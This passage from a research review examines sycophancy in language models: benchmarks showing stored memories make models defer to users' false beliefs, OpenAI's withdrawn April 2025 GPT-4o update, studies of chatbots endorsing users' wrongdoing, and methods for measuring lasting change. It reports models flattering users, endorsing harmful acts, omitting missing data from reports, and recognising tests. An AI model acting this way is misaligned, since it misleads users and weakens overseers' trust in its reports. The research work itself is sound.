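For three of the five models, a profile had far more effect than the history it came from. But the prompt that supplied the profile also included an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. Testing this would require giving models the profile without the instruction.

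The students also rated how closely explanations of political topics matched their own views. Having a student's history in context made no significant difference to these ratings on average. But when the model could accurately infer a student's politics, the student rated its explanations about 0.25 to 0.5 points closer to their own views on a four-point scale. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred students' politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases, compared with 45% for Claude Sonnet 4.

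Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who separated warranted from unwarranted agreement in preference data, used the same grader to compare kinds of context. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages in which invented users made claims, most of them doubtful, and varied the context before each message. The table shows how much each kind of context changed the rate of inappropriate agreement, compared with the message alone.

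| Context before the message | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of the user | +6.97 |
| Profile, then 32,000 tokens of that user's conversation | +3.53 |
| Profile, then 32,000 tokens of science, mathematics and coding | +2.42 |
| 32,000 tokens including personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| 32,000 tokens of science, mathematics and coding, no profile | −1.45 |

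The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points in Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so the details have to fit the user. Agreement did rise when the model was given another person's conversation, perhaps because any personal conversation makes a model more accommodating. The profile's effect weakened when a long text separated it from the message, which suggests that a product with stored memory is most prone to inappropriate agreement at the start of a new session.

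The messages in the Meta experiment stated the user's claim openly, so its results show that knowing about a user can make a model less willing to challenge what that user says now. MIST used neutral questions and shows that a user's old belief can change an answer even when the user doesn't repeat it.

Jain and colleagues found that impersonal text also made some models more sycophantic, by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. These increases conflict with the small decrease the Meta study found across its 14 models. The Llama figure is weak evidence because that model produced gibberish after more than half of the impersonal texts, and the researchers excluded those cases.

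### Finding the right memory and misusing it

Developers usually test whether memory systems can recall what a user said. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests what a model does with a memory after retrieving it. Some tasks require the model to set a memory aside. For example, a user's fondness for a city shouldn't affect the model's answer about which city is the capital. Other tasks require the model to follow the user's latest preference instead of an earlier one, or to use a preference in a recommendation.

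All seven memory systems tested made both models less accurate on factual questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74.3% of the time without memory and 56.3–63.4% with it. The share of answers that followed the user's mistaken memory rose from 18.7% to 32.0–42.7%. The accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, fell from 49.1% to 26.0–36.0%.

In MemSyco-Bench, putting the whole conversation in context lowered DeepSeek's accuracy to 61.7%, about as much harm as most of the memory systems caused. In MIST, it did little harm. One likely reason is that MIST's standard conversations contain an explicit correction, whereas in MemSyco-Bench the user's belief comes up only in passing. If so, keeping the whole conversation in context avoids the harm only when someone challenged the mistake at the time.

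Better retrieval would not solve the problem. With three of the memory systems, Xiang and colleagues found that 61–62% of Qwen3-8B's errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant information. In tasks where a user's preference conflicted with evidence, the A-Mem system supplied both every time, yet Qwen3-8B was right only 25.9% of the time. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 82.6% with the same system, so how the model handles conflicting information matters a great deal.

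PersistBench reports much worse results. Pulipaka and colleagues put 4 to 16 memories in the instructions given to 18 models, then asked 200 questions that called for an objective answer. The median model failed on 97.8% of them by deferring to the user's stored beliefs or self-image. GPT-5.2 did best but still failed on 59.0%, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 87.5% and Gemini 3 Pro on all 200.

These rates do not estimate how often memory misleads models in ordinary use. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, then kept the most effective ones. They also asked each question three times and counted a failure if any answer was bad. Under this rule, a model that failed 60% of the time on each independent attempt would have a 94% failure rate. Switching memory off reduced the failures substantially, so stored beliefs contributed to them. Still,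 the benchmark is more useful for comparing models than for judging the size of the risk.

The same benchmark includes 100 questions on which memory should help. How well a model used memory on these questions was only weakly related to how well it resisted memory on the others. Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2% of the 100 questions and Gemini 3 Pro failed 4%, although Gemini failed every sycophancy question. A company that tests only recall could therefore release a product that remembers users well but defers to their mistakes.

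*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) found that memory lowered models' scores by 26.2–61.1% relative to the same models without it. These scores cover more than sycophancy, because three quarters of the 1,700 items test for repetitive answers or irrelevant personal references. On the items about false factual claims, Mem0 reduced GPT-4o mini's score for resisting the user from 81.0 to 44.4 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.6 to 61.4. In a separate analysis, models gave on average more than twice as much attention to each token of memory as to each token of the question, although this doesn't prove that the extra attention caused the errors.

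### Remedies and what they cost

Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0 and tested whether each one harmed recall, using 1,986 questions about long dialogues. The middle columns show how often models switched to the user's mistaken view.

| Version of Mem0 | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4.3% | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that memories may contain misconceptions | 2.4% | 26.5% | 72.6% |
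| Notes also drawn from the assistant's messages | 2.2% | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| Prose summary in place of extracted notes | 1.3% | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries worked best. They were about as short as ordinary notes but recorded what each side had said, and with them the model kept its correct answer on the smoking question. But the rate on moral dilemmas was still about twice GPT-5.2's rate with the whole conversation. The summaries also have no way to reconcile new information with old, so Bensal and colleagues expect them to work less well as a user's history grows.

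The method of including the assistant's messages is too crude for a real product. It relabelled those messages as the user's, so some notes attributed conflicting views to a user who had held only one. A better system would save both statements and record who made each.

Other remedies have larger drawbacks. Xiang and colleagues told DeepSeek-V4-Flash to use memory only when appropriate. This helped when memory conflicted with evidence, but performance on personal recommendations fell by 13–21%. Asking "Are you sure?" worsened results in most tasks, apparently because it made the model rely more on the memory. In OP-Bench, methods that made a model check or condense its memories improved scores by up to 20.0%, but the more effective ones often reduced recall, by as much as 8.5%.

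A developer could also retrieve fewer memories. In PersistBench, a strict similarity threshold cut the average rate of sycophantic failure from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions that needed memory rose from 20% to 97%, which is close to having no memory. Using a language model to pick the relevant memories raised those failures only from 19% to 27%, but it left sycophancy almost unchanged. A user's opinion about a diet is relevant to a question about that diet, so a filter for relevance would keep it. The filter also needs to judge whether a memory is evidence for the answer.

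Using memories selectively looks promising. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and Zhou (2026) tested a gate that keeps, rewrites or drops each memory separately. On MemSyco-Bench, the gate preserved substantially more accuracy in four open models than removing all memory did. This advantage remained when the researchers altered the models' activations to make them more sycophantic. Altering activations to reduce sycophancy added no clear benefit beyond the gate's. Pulipaka and colleagues also had an optimisation program write instructions for using memory. The best version told models to sort memories by relevance and never to treat a user's opinions as facts. It gave a better balance than telling them to ignore memory by default.

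### What lasts, and for how long

In all these experiments, the model had the same weights with and without the memory, so deleting the notes would remove their influence from the next session. The user's belief lasts because it is stored in a database, and the experiments don't show that a model has learned to agree with that user.

How readily a model follows such notes does depend on its weights, and it varies widely between models. A developer could presumably train a model to treat a stored opinion as information about the user and not as evidence about the world. But success on one test doesn't guarantee success on another. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate of sycophantic failure in PersistBench, yet with Mem0 it abandoned 41% of its correct answers to MIST's moral dilemmas. None of the experiments measured whether stored beliefs change a model's stated probabilities, so the effect of these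 beliefs on calibration is unknown.

Most of the studies also compare conditions at only one point in time. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of conversation but tested the models only on the finished histories, so their results don't show whether sycophancy grew from the third day to the fourteenth. It might grow if a system saved a belief, the model endorsed it, and the system then saved the endorsement too. It might also level off once the profile contained the user's main opinions.

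Few studies follow the same users and the same model over weeks. Three from 2026 follow people over repeated sessions, but they report on the users, not on changes in the model's answers. *Tailored to you* (2026) compared chatbots with and without personalisation over several sessions. Users found the chatbot more competent over time whether or not it had memory, and memory made no difference to how appropriate they found its replies. These ratings don't measure whether the replies became less accurate, since a user may be happy with an answer that repeats their own mistake.

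The other two studies assigned people to AI systems with preset behavior and followed them for three weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) measured changes in how people felt about their close relationships. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) tracked how often people asked the AI subjective personal questions. Such use rose significantly with a sycophantic AI but not with a balanced one, though a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two trends (p = 0.99). Because the researchers set each AI's behavior, neither study could show whether an ordinary assistant becomes more agreeable as it stores more notes about a user.

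## What deployed chatbots and their users show

In most laboratory tests, a researcher writes the questions and a script or another model plays the user. With a released chatbot, people ask whatever they like, and the developer keeps changing the model while they use it. Records from deployment can show how often chatbots side with users and how this affects people, but they rarely isolate the cause. The best-documented case is a ChatGPT update that OpenAI began to withdraw four days after the rollout started.

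### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, it typically tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single new model. During reinforcement learning, it scored responses on several signals at once, such as whether they were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed OpenAI's published rules for its models, and whether users liked them.

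The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. The resulting model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new signal was often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users' ratings sometimes favour the more agreeable response.

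OpenAI says that each change had looked beneficial by itself. The optimisation formula for RLHF shows how changes that seem harmless separately can together make a model more agreeable. Suppose the main reward is 0.5 higher for correcting the muscle myth than for agreeing with it, which at β = 4 lowers the rate of agreement from 30% to 5%. A change to the training that narrows this gap by 0.3 would bring the rate to 16%, still well below the original 30%. A second change of the same size would also give 16% by itself, but the two together would make the reward 0.1 higher for agreeing and raise the rate to 39%. A developer who tested the changes only one at a time would therefore miss that the combination makes the model agree more often than it did at the start.

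Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of ability and behaviour. In an A/B test, which compared a small share of users given the new version with everyone else, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI put the favourable results ahead of the testers' unease and released the model.

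The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, early usage and users' reactions had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Its first account blamed too much weight on short-term feedback and promised changes to training and system prompts. In the second, OpenAI committed itself to changing how it approves models:

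- Problems of behaviour, including hallucination, deception and personality, can block a launch even when A/B tests look good and the only evidence against the model is testers' judgement.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the review before release.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Announcements of updates, including small ones, list known limitations.

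OpenAI made these promises within a week of the failure. The first is the most important, because the existing process had produced a correct warning but no rule required the company to act on it.

### What one withdrawal can show about cause

The episode is good evidence that the update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. Users had the old model, then the new one, then the old one again within a few days, and OpenAI describes the restored version as more balanced. Little else about ChatGPT or its users is likely to have changed as much in that time.

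The rollback is much weaker evidence about which part of the update caused the sycophancy, because it reversed everything at once. Separating the effects of the three changes (user ratings, memory and fresher data) would mean training a model for each of the eight possible combinations and giving them all the same test of sycophancy. OpenAI's accounts describe no such comparison. Its earlier tests of the individual changes can't identify the cause either, because its launch tests didn't measure sycophancy.

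GPT-4o's sycophancy probably came from one kind of human feedback, the thumbs data, which was given by the same people who had written the prompts. People often cite the case as proof that human feedback in general makes models sycophantic, but GPT-4o had already been trained on human preferences, and by OpenAI's account the main reward signal was limiting sycophancy when the thumbs data was added. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that rewards become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also give the feedback. The GPT-4o case is consistent with their conjecture but doesn't test it.

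OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did so. The later experiments with profiles and stored notes give more reason to suspect a general effect, though none tested the April model.

The change to the system prompt reduced the problem without altering the weights, much as an instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra. The updated GPT-4o could still give more balanced replies, but was less likely to do so without being instructed to.

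### How often chatbots take the user's side

The April update stood out because it was worse than the version before it, which leaves open how sycophantic ordinary versions were. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 models with human advisers. They studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a model endorses the user's actions or self-image rather than a factual claim. The preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists the models, which include GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The researchers tested them between March and August 2025, so the results describe an earlier generation.

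The first test used 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered in popular Reddit replies or professional advice columns. GPT-4o labelled whether each response explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The human advisers did so 39% of the time.

The paper's summary gives the main result as models affirming users "49% more often than humans", but the chart of the results shows that this must be a difference in percentage points. Its labels give each model's difference from the 39% human baseline, with an average of 48. A neighbouring chart uses the same kind of label where the human baseline is zero, which makes a relative increase impossible to calculate. The news site The Decoder also reads the chart this way, with models ranging from 38 to 55 points above the baseline. The models therefore endorsed the user's action about 87% of the time, more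 than twice as often as people did. The usual wording makes the finding sound much smaller, because a relative increase of 49% would put the models at about 58%.

The 87% is the share of approvals among responses that took an explicit position, leaving out those that were neutral or simply helped without commenting. The median model took a position in 885 of 3,027 responses, or about 29%. When Cheng and colleagues counted the remaining responses in various ways, the models still endorsed users' actions much more than people did. However, the human baseline may be harsh, since popular Reddit replies and newspaper columns are probably blunter than advice from a friend.

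A second test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts in which the community had judged the writer to be at fault. One writer had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging from a branch. The top reply explained that the lack of bins was deliberate, because visitors are expected to take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable". On average, the models cleared the writer in 51% of cases.

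That number shows that the models were poor guides to the community's judgement, but it doesn't show that they lean towards the user. The models had to choose between two verdicts, and the set contained no writers whom the community had cleared. A model that chose at random would also have cleared about half the writers in the set. To detect a lean towards the user, one would also need to know how often the models blame writers who did nothing wrong.

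The third test used 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document. The models endorsed the act in 47% of the responses that took a position. The test had no human baseline, but the rate is still troubling because few people would defend forging a signature.

### People who felt more in the right

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the Reddit community had blamed the writer and GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or explained why it was wrong. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or mechanical, and the other varied whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with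 a chatbot for eight turns.

The table shows the estimated effect of the sycophantic version compared with the other one. Participants answered on a scale from 1 to 7, except for trust, which was rated from 0 to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
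| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People who received approval felt more in the right and less inclined to make amends, but rated the adviser higher and were more willing to use it again. In an exploratory analysis of participants' messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

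Neither a warm tone nor the belief that a human had written the reply significantly changed how right people felt or how willing they were to apologise, although people placed more trust in a writer they believed was human. Making a chatbot sound less friendly or labelling its advice as AI-generated would therefore probably do little to protect users. The expert testers at OpenAI who worried mainly about tone may have focused on the less harmful part of the change.

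Participants were poor at detecting the bias. In the preprint, Cheng and colleagues report that 7% of those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to the critical one. The sycophantic chatbot brought up how the other person might see the conflict in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the critical one, so it could mislead people by omission without stating anything false.

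The live chat is the most realistic of the three experiments, but it has the weakest comparison. The sycophantic chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other was told to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so neither weighed the evidence. The researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were presumably right, and the critical chatbot would have pushed them in the wrong direction. The difference of 1.03 combines any increase from the approval with any decrease from the criticism.

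Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. Nobody in these experiments talked to a calibrated adviser, which wouldn't have to be neutral. It could tell some users that they were clearly at fault, others that they weren't, and many that it had heard only one side. The imagined conflicts are better evidence of harm, because there the critical reply matched a consensus that the participants had not seen.

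### Why developers may drift towards agreement

A developer that rewards what users like can make its model sycophantic without intending to. Users' ratings feed into training, as they did in the April update to GPT-4o, and A/B tests then favour the version that people rate more highly and use more. Judging by the ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, a version that agrees more should do well in both training and testing. The GPT-4o update passed its A/B test in this way. People who return more often are also worth more to the company.

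User ratings can favor agreeable replies over accurate ones, partly because users often rate a reply before they can tell whether it was right. A user may give a thumbs-up to a reply that blames their sister for a quarrel and learn a week later, if at all, that the sister had a point. The rating reflects how much the user liked the reply, but not the harm it did. Ratings are more informative when mistakes show up quickly, as when code fails to run.

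Cheng and colleagues conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. They propose that regulators require tests of sycophancy before release, and that developers train for users' long-term interests as well as their immediate satisfaction. Their experiments support the claim about market forces less firmly than it may seem, because they measured only what people intended to do after a single exchange and compared the sycophantic adviser with one that took the other side. An honest adviser that people came to trust over months might retain more users than either.

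The small group in the A/B test liked the new model, but within two days of its full release in April 2025, users' reactions helped persuade OpenAI to withdraw it. People may enjoy agreement in a single reply and still dislike a product that agrees with everything. That dislike protects them from conspicuous flattery, but much less from ordinary flattery, which participants in the experiments took for fair advice.

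In its first response to the incident, OpenAI said that one default personality can't suit 500 million people. That is true of warmth, humour and length, but if users can also choose how readily the chatbot contradicts them, those who most need contradiction may be the first to turn it off.

### What developers report about current models

Developers publish most of their own test results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. These cards now cover sycophancy and honesty much more often than they did in early 2025, though many findings compare a model with its predecessor rather than give absolute rates. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that hallucination and sycophancy are "markedly improved" over Sonnet 4.6. It adds a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which suggests that the company also watches for the opposite fault, discouraging people too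 much.

Sonnet 5 still adopted most of the users' unsupported suggestions in Shapira and colleagues' experiment, and gave in on most false premises under sustained pressure. These results are consistent with the marked improvement Anthropic found, because Sonnet 4.6 might have done worse on the same tests.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which followed in November, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Their system card reports a biology exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on difficult research tasks. The card calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026) because it overestimated how original a small variation on existing work was. Yet 13 of the 16 people who worked on one of the tasks thought they could not have finished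 it in the time allowed without the model. They could reasonably value its help even though it misjudged the worth of the ideas, but a survey of their satisfaction would have missed that misjudgment.

A model can also overstate its work by leaving something out. If it reports that an analysis is finished and doesn't mention that half the data was unavailable, the user will trust the result more than the evidence warrants. A test of sycophancy would not detect this fault, because nobody has expressed an opinion for the model to agree with.

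Factual accuracy is easier to quantify. The news site Aigazine gives these figures from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, published in December 2025 and now several models out of date. A model with web access checked for errors in answers to prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
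| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 on both measures, so a newer version isn't always an improvement. The second column is much higher because one response can contain many claims. Neither column measures calibration, because neither shows whether GPT-5.2 hedged only the 0.8% of claims that were wrong, which would tell users which ones to check, or stated every claim with equal confidence. A model can also lower its error rate by declining to answer, so an evaluator would need its abstention rate too.

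Scores from different developers can't be used to rank their models. Each company chooses its own prompts, definitions and grader, and the grader alone can change the result substantially. When Pulipaka and colleagues had two models judge the same conversations, one flagged more than twice as many as the other. Comparisons between two versions from one developer are sounder if the test stayed the same. Even then, consecutive versions usually differ in their data, rewards and size, so a better score seldom shows which change was responsible. The result may also not carry over to real users, since models increasingly recognise tests. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that internal readings linked that recognition to a choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2.

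### Measurements on real conversations

Developers can avoid some of these problems by studying what their models do in use. OpenAI did this for software work with a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, another OpenAI model. The tasks are realistic, but the flags cover misconduct in general and don't measure sycophancy or overconfidence separately.

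Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in conversations where people sought advice about their lives. According to *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, the classifier assessed whether Claude was willing to push back, maintain a position when challenged, give praise in proportion to merit and speak frankly. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

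The 9% isn't directly comparable with the 87% of explicit judgements that endorsed the user in Cheng and colleagues' first test. Cheng and colleagues counted every explicit endorsement, deserved or not, as a share of responses that took a position, and compared the result with that of human advisers. Anthropic's classifier flagged only agreement that seemed unwarranted, and the 9% is a share of all conversations. The models and users also differed, so the gap is little evidence of whether Claude had improved.

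The differences between topics are more informative, because the same classifier produced them all. In a conversation about a relationship, the model usually gets only one party's account and cannot check it. Voters on Chatbot Arena most strongly preferred the softer response when a user made a doubtful moral or interpersonal claim, so a model trained on such votes could be expected to give way most often in these conversations. People who bring these conflicts to a chatbot may also care more about the answer than those who ask about careers, and press harder for the one they want.

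Spirituality is a more doubtful case. If a user describes a sense that their late father is watching over them, a model that doesn't argue may simply be tactful, and there is no answer key for how confident it should be. The classifier may count some of this tact as sycophancy. But if a user believes that a spirit has told them to stop taking their medication, the model can weigh that belief against medical evidence. The 38% rate combines both kinds of case, so a developer who trained indiscriminately to lower it could produce a model that argues with grieving users about beliefs like the first.

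The classifier also can't determine whether a model was right to change its position. A user who replies "you've misunderstood, she had already agreed to it" may be supplying a decisive fact or inventing an excuse, and the transcript often looks the same either way. Real conversations are the best evidence of how often users apply pressure and on which subjects, but they rarely include the outcomes needed to judge how confident the model should have been.

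## What would count as evidence of lasting change

In an experiment, unlike in a real conversation, the researcher knows the correct answer and can run a second copy of the conversation in which the user gives no opinion. Comparing the model's two answers shows the effect of the opinion. Repeating the comparison in settings that have little in common with the training shows whether the training changed the model generally or only in situations like those in the training.

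### The stance effect

The stance effect is the change in a model's answer caused only by learning what the user believes:

stance effect = P(model answers X when the user believes X) − P(model answers X when the user states no belief)

Suppose a model endorses the false claim that muscle turns into fat in 5% of its answers when a user just asks, and in 25% when the user adds that they believe it. The stance effect is 20 percentage points. If the rate were 25% in both cases, the effect would be zero and the errors would come from ignorance. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) defines sycophancy in much the same way, and its control prompts keep the question but neutralise the opinion. Adding a version in which a third party holds the belief, as BASIL does, shows how much of the effect comes from merely mentioning the claim.

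Counting changed answers is a poor substitute for measuring the difference between two probabilities, because chance changes inflate the count but cancel out in the difference. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 12,165 yes-or-no questions based on Chinese web searches, with "uncertain" also allowed as an answer. When the user stated a wrong belief, DeepSeek without reasoning changed 12.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones and another 18.4% to "uncertain". Yet accuracy never fell by more than 5.2 points in any of the six combinations of model and reasoning setting. Many of DeepSeek's other answers must therefore have become correct after the user said something false, some of them probably by chance, since a model often answers the same question differently when asked twice.

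The retreats to "uncertain" would not show up in the stance effect for the wrong answer, because the model never gave that answer, so an evaluator has to record the model's confidence as well as its choice. Instructions against sycophancy can cause the same kind of retreat. They raised the accuracy of Qwen with reasoning by 7.2 points, but did not improve DeepSeek or Doubao, which moved many correct answers to "uncertain" when run without reasoning.

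### Why mistaken users are not enough

The table gives invented results for four models on questions with two possible answers. Each model is right 70% of the time when the user states no belief.

| Model's habit | Accuracy, user wrong | Accuracy, user right | Accuracy, reliable source right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defers to the user | 45% | 95% | 95% |
| Contradicts the user | 82% | 55% | 60% |
| Ignores everyone | 70% | 70% | 71% |
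| Weighs the source | 67% | 73% | 93% |

A test with only mistaken users would rank the contrarian model first. Adding users who are right would reveal its flaw, but the model that ignores everyone would still score as well as the one that weighs the source. Only the last column distinguishes those two. Efforts to reduce sycophancy do risk producing a model that ignores everyone. Shapira and colleagues tried instructions that reduced sycophancy but also reduced models' willingness to follow reliable sources. Across the frontier models, the two reductions had a correlation of 0.87.

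Evaluators should measure calibration directly, since a model whose answers are unaffected by the user's stance can still be overconfident. They should also calculate calibration error separately for users who are right and users who are wrong. Suppose the deferential model states 70% confidence in every answer, but is correct 95% of the time when the user is right and 45% of the time when the user is wrong. If half of its users are wrong, it is correct 70% of the time overall, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though its confidence is 25 points too low with the first group and 25 points too high with the second. Some gap between the groups is legitimate, because even a model that gives users' views their proper weight cannot identify which users are right.

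If a prompt states the user's belief but not how reliable the user is, it is unclear how much weight the model should give that belief. The evaluator can resolve this by telling the model that the user has been right on half of similar questions. On a yes-or-no question, the user's belief then carries no information, so any effect it has on the model's answer is an error.

### Comparisons that rule out other explanations

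The experiment trains two copies of the same model. One copy receives the intervention, such as a Brier reward or conversations graded for honesty, and the other receives the same amount of ordinary training. Without the second copy, researchers couldn't tell whether an improvement came from the intervention or just from more training. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained a copy on the same conversations with a different reward, which rules out practice with difficult cases as the sole explanation.

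Each kind of training needs several runs, because two runs of the same recipe can differ by chance, and adding test questions can't correct for having only one run of each kind. Small numbers of models also make significance tests unreliable. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, comparisons among 11–20 models produce false positives 8–12% of the time, rather than the intended 5%.

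Each test question starts a new session with an empty context. Otherwise, a model may stick to an answer because it has already given it, or speak frankly because the user asked it to at the start of the conversation.

The questions should also cover subjects and kinds of task that the training left out. If the model was trained to answer trivia questions and give its confidence as a percentage, the test might ask about contract law, or request a marketing plan that takes a doubtful claim for granted. This tests whether the model learned more than a subject or a format. The researchers should choose these tasks before training begins, or they could favour, even unwittingly, the ones on which the trained model does well.

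Running the test with stored memory on and off, with the same notes for both copies of the model, shows whether the improvement depends on those notes. If the improvement disappears when the experimenter deletes the notes, it came from the notes and not from the weights. If it disappears when the notes are present, it depended on the model knowing nothing about the user.

Changing the assistant's name and system prompt shows whether the tendency depends on one named character or on the developer's standing instructions. Results with one set of instructions do not reliably predict results with another. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) found that the same scaffolding, meaning the prompts and software around a model, raised one model to the top of one measure and left another model unchanged. It recommends that evaluators report which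 model, scaffolding and context they tested.

Finally, researchers give both copies the same further training, once on ordinary data and once on data that rewards agreement, and then test them again. If the copies still differ, the change was more than a superficial one that the next update would remove. Existing persistence tests have not always used such a matched control.

If the intervention has produced a disposition, the trained copies should show a smaller stance effect than the control copies in all of these settings, be better calibrated, and follow good evidence just as readily as the controls do. If it has taught compliance in the moment, the advantage should be large in situations that resemble the training and smaller elsewhere. An advantage that persists on new subjects but disappears under another name would fit the persona account, in which training strengthens a particular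 character.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose the control copy gives way to unsupported beliefs 13% of the time and the trained copy 10%. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means that if the difference is real, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding it statistically significant. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, calculates the required number with a standard approximation. For a 5% significance level, it comes to

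n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. For 10% and 13%, the answer is about 1,770 independent cases per condition. Telling 10% from 20% takes only about 200, while telling 10% from 11% takes about 14,750.

Comparing two stance effects takes more cases, because each effect is a difference between two rates. Suppose both copies choose a particular wrong answer 10% of the time when the user states no belief. When the user says they believe that answer, the control copy chooses it 23% of the time and the trained copy 20%. The stance effects are then 13 and 10 points, and detecting that 3-point difference with separate questions would take about 4,510 cases in each of the four conditions.

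The experimenter can reduce the number of questions needed by giving every condition the same questions and analysing the differences question by question, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If the two copies' results on the same questions correlate at 0.5, comparing 10% with 13% takes about 890 questions instead of 1,770. Asking each question several times also helps. In one of Miller's examples, four answers per question halve the variance of the average score, but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the choice of questions still varies.

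Questions made from one template are not independent. If a model gives way when a user misremembers the capital of Australia, it will probably do the same for Canada. *GYROval* gives the usual correction, in which the experimenter divides the number of questions by

1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of questions per template and ρ is the correlation between results from the same template. Suppose a researcher writes 59 templates and fills in each one 30 times, for 1,770 questions. With a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 9.7, so the questions are worth about 182 independent ones, too few even to tell 10% from 20% with 80% power. More variants would hardly help, because 59 templates can never be worth more than about 197 independent questions at that correlation. The researcher would need some 570 templates.

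Miller found effects of this size in practice. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, accounting for this grouping made the standard error just over three times as large, which is equivalent to having about a ninth as many questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the same correction increased the standard error by only 10%, so the evaluator has to measure the correlation in each case.

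Testing in many settings increases the risk of a false positive. With six independent comparisons and no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is about 26%. *evalci* offers standard corrections for this. But a claim about a disposition requires an effect in every setting, so the risk there is missing a real one. If the effect is real in all six settings and each comparison has 80% power, the chance that all six reach significance is only about 26%. An evaluator who insisted on six significant results would usually reject a genuine disposition. For an 80% chance that all six reach significance, each comparison would need about 3,180 cases per condition instead of 1,770.

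### Recognised tests, biased graders and missing answers

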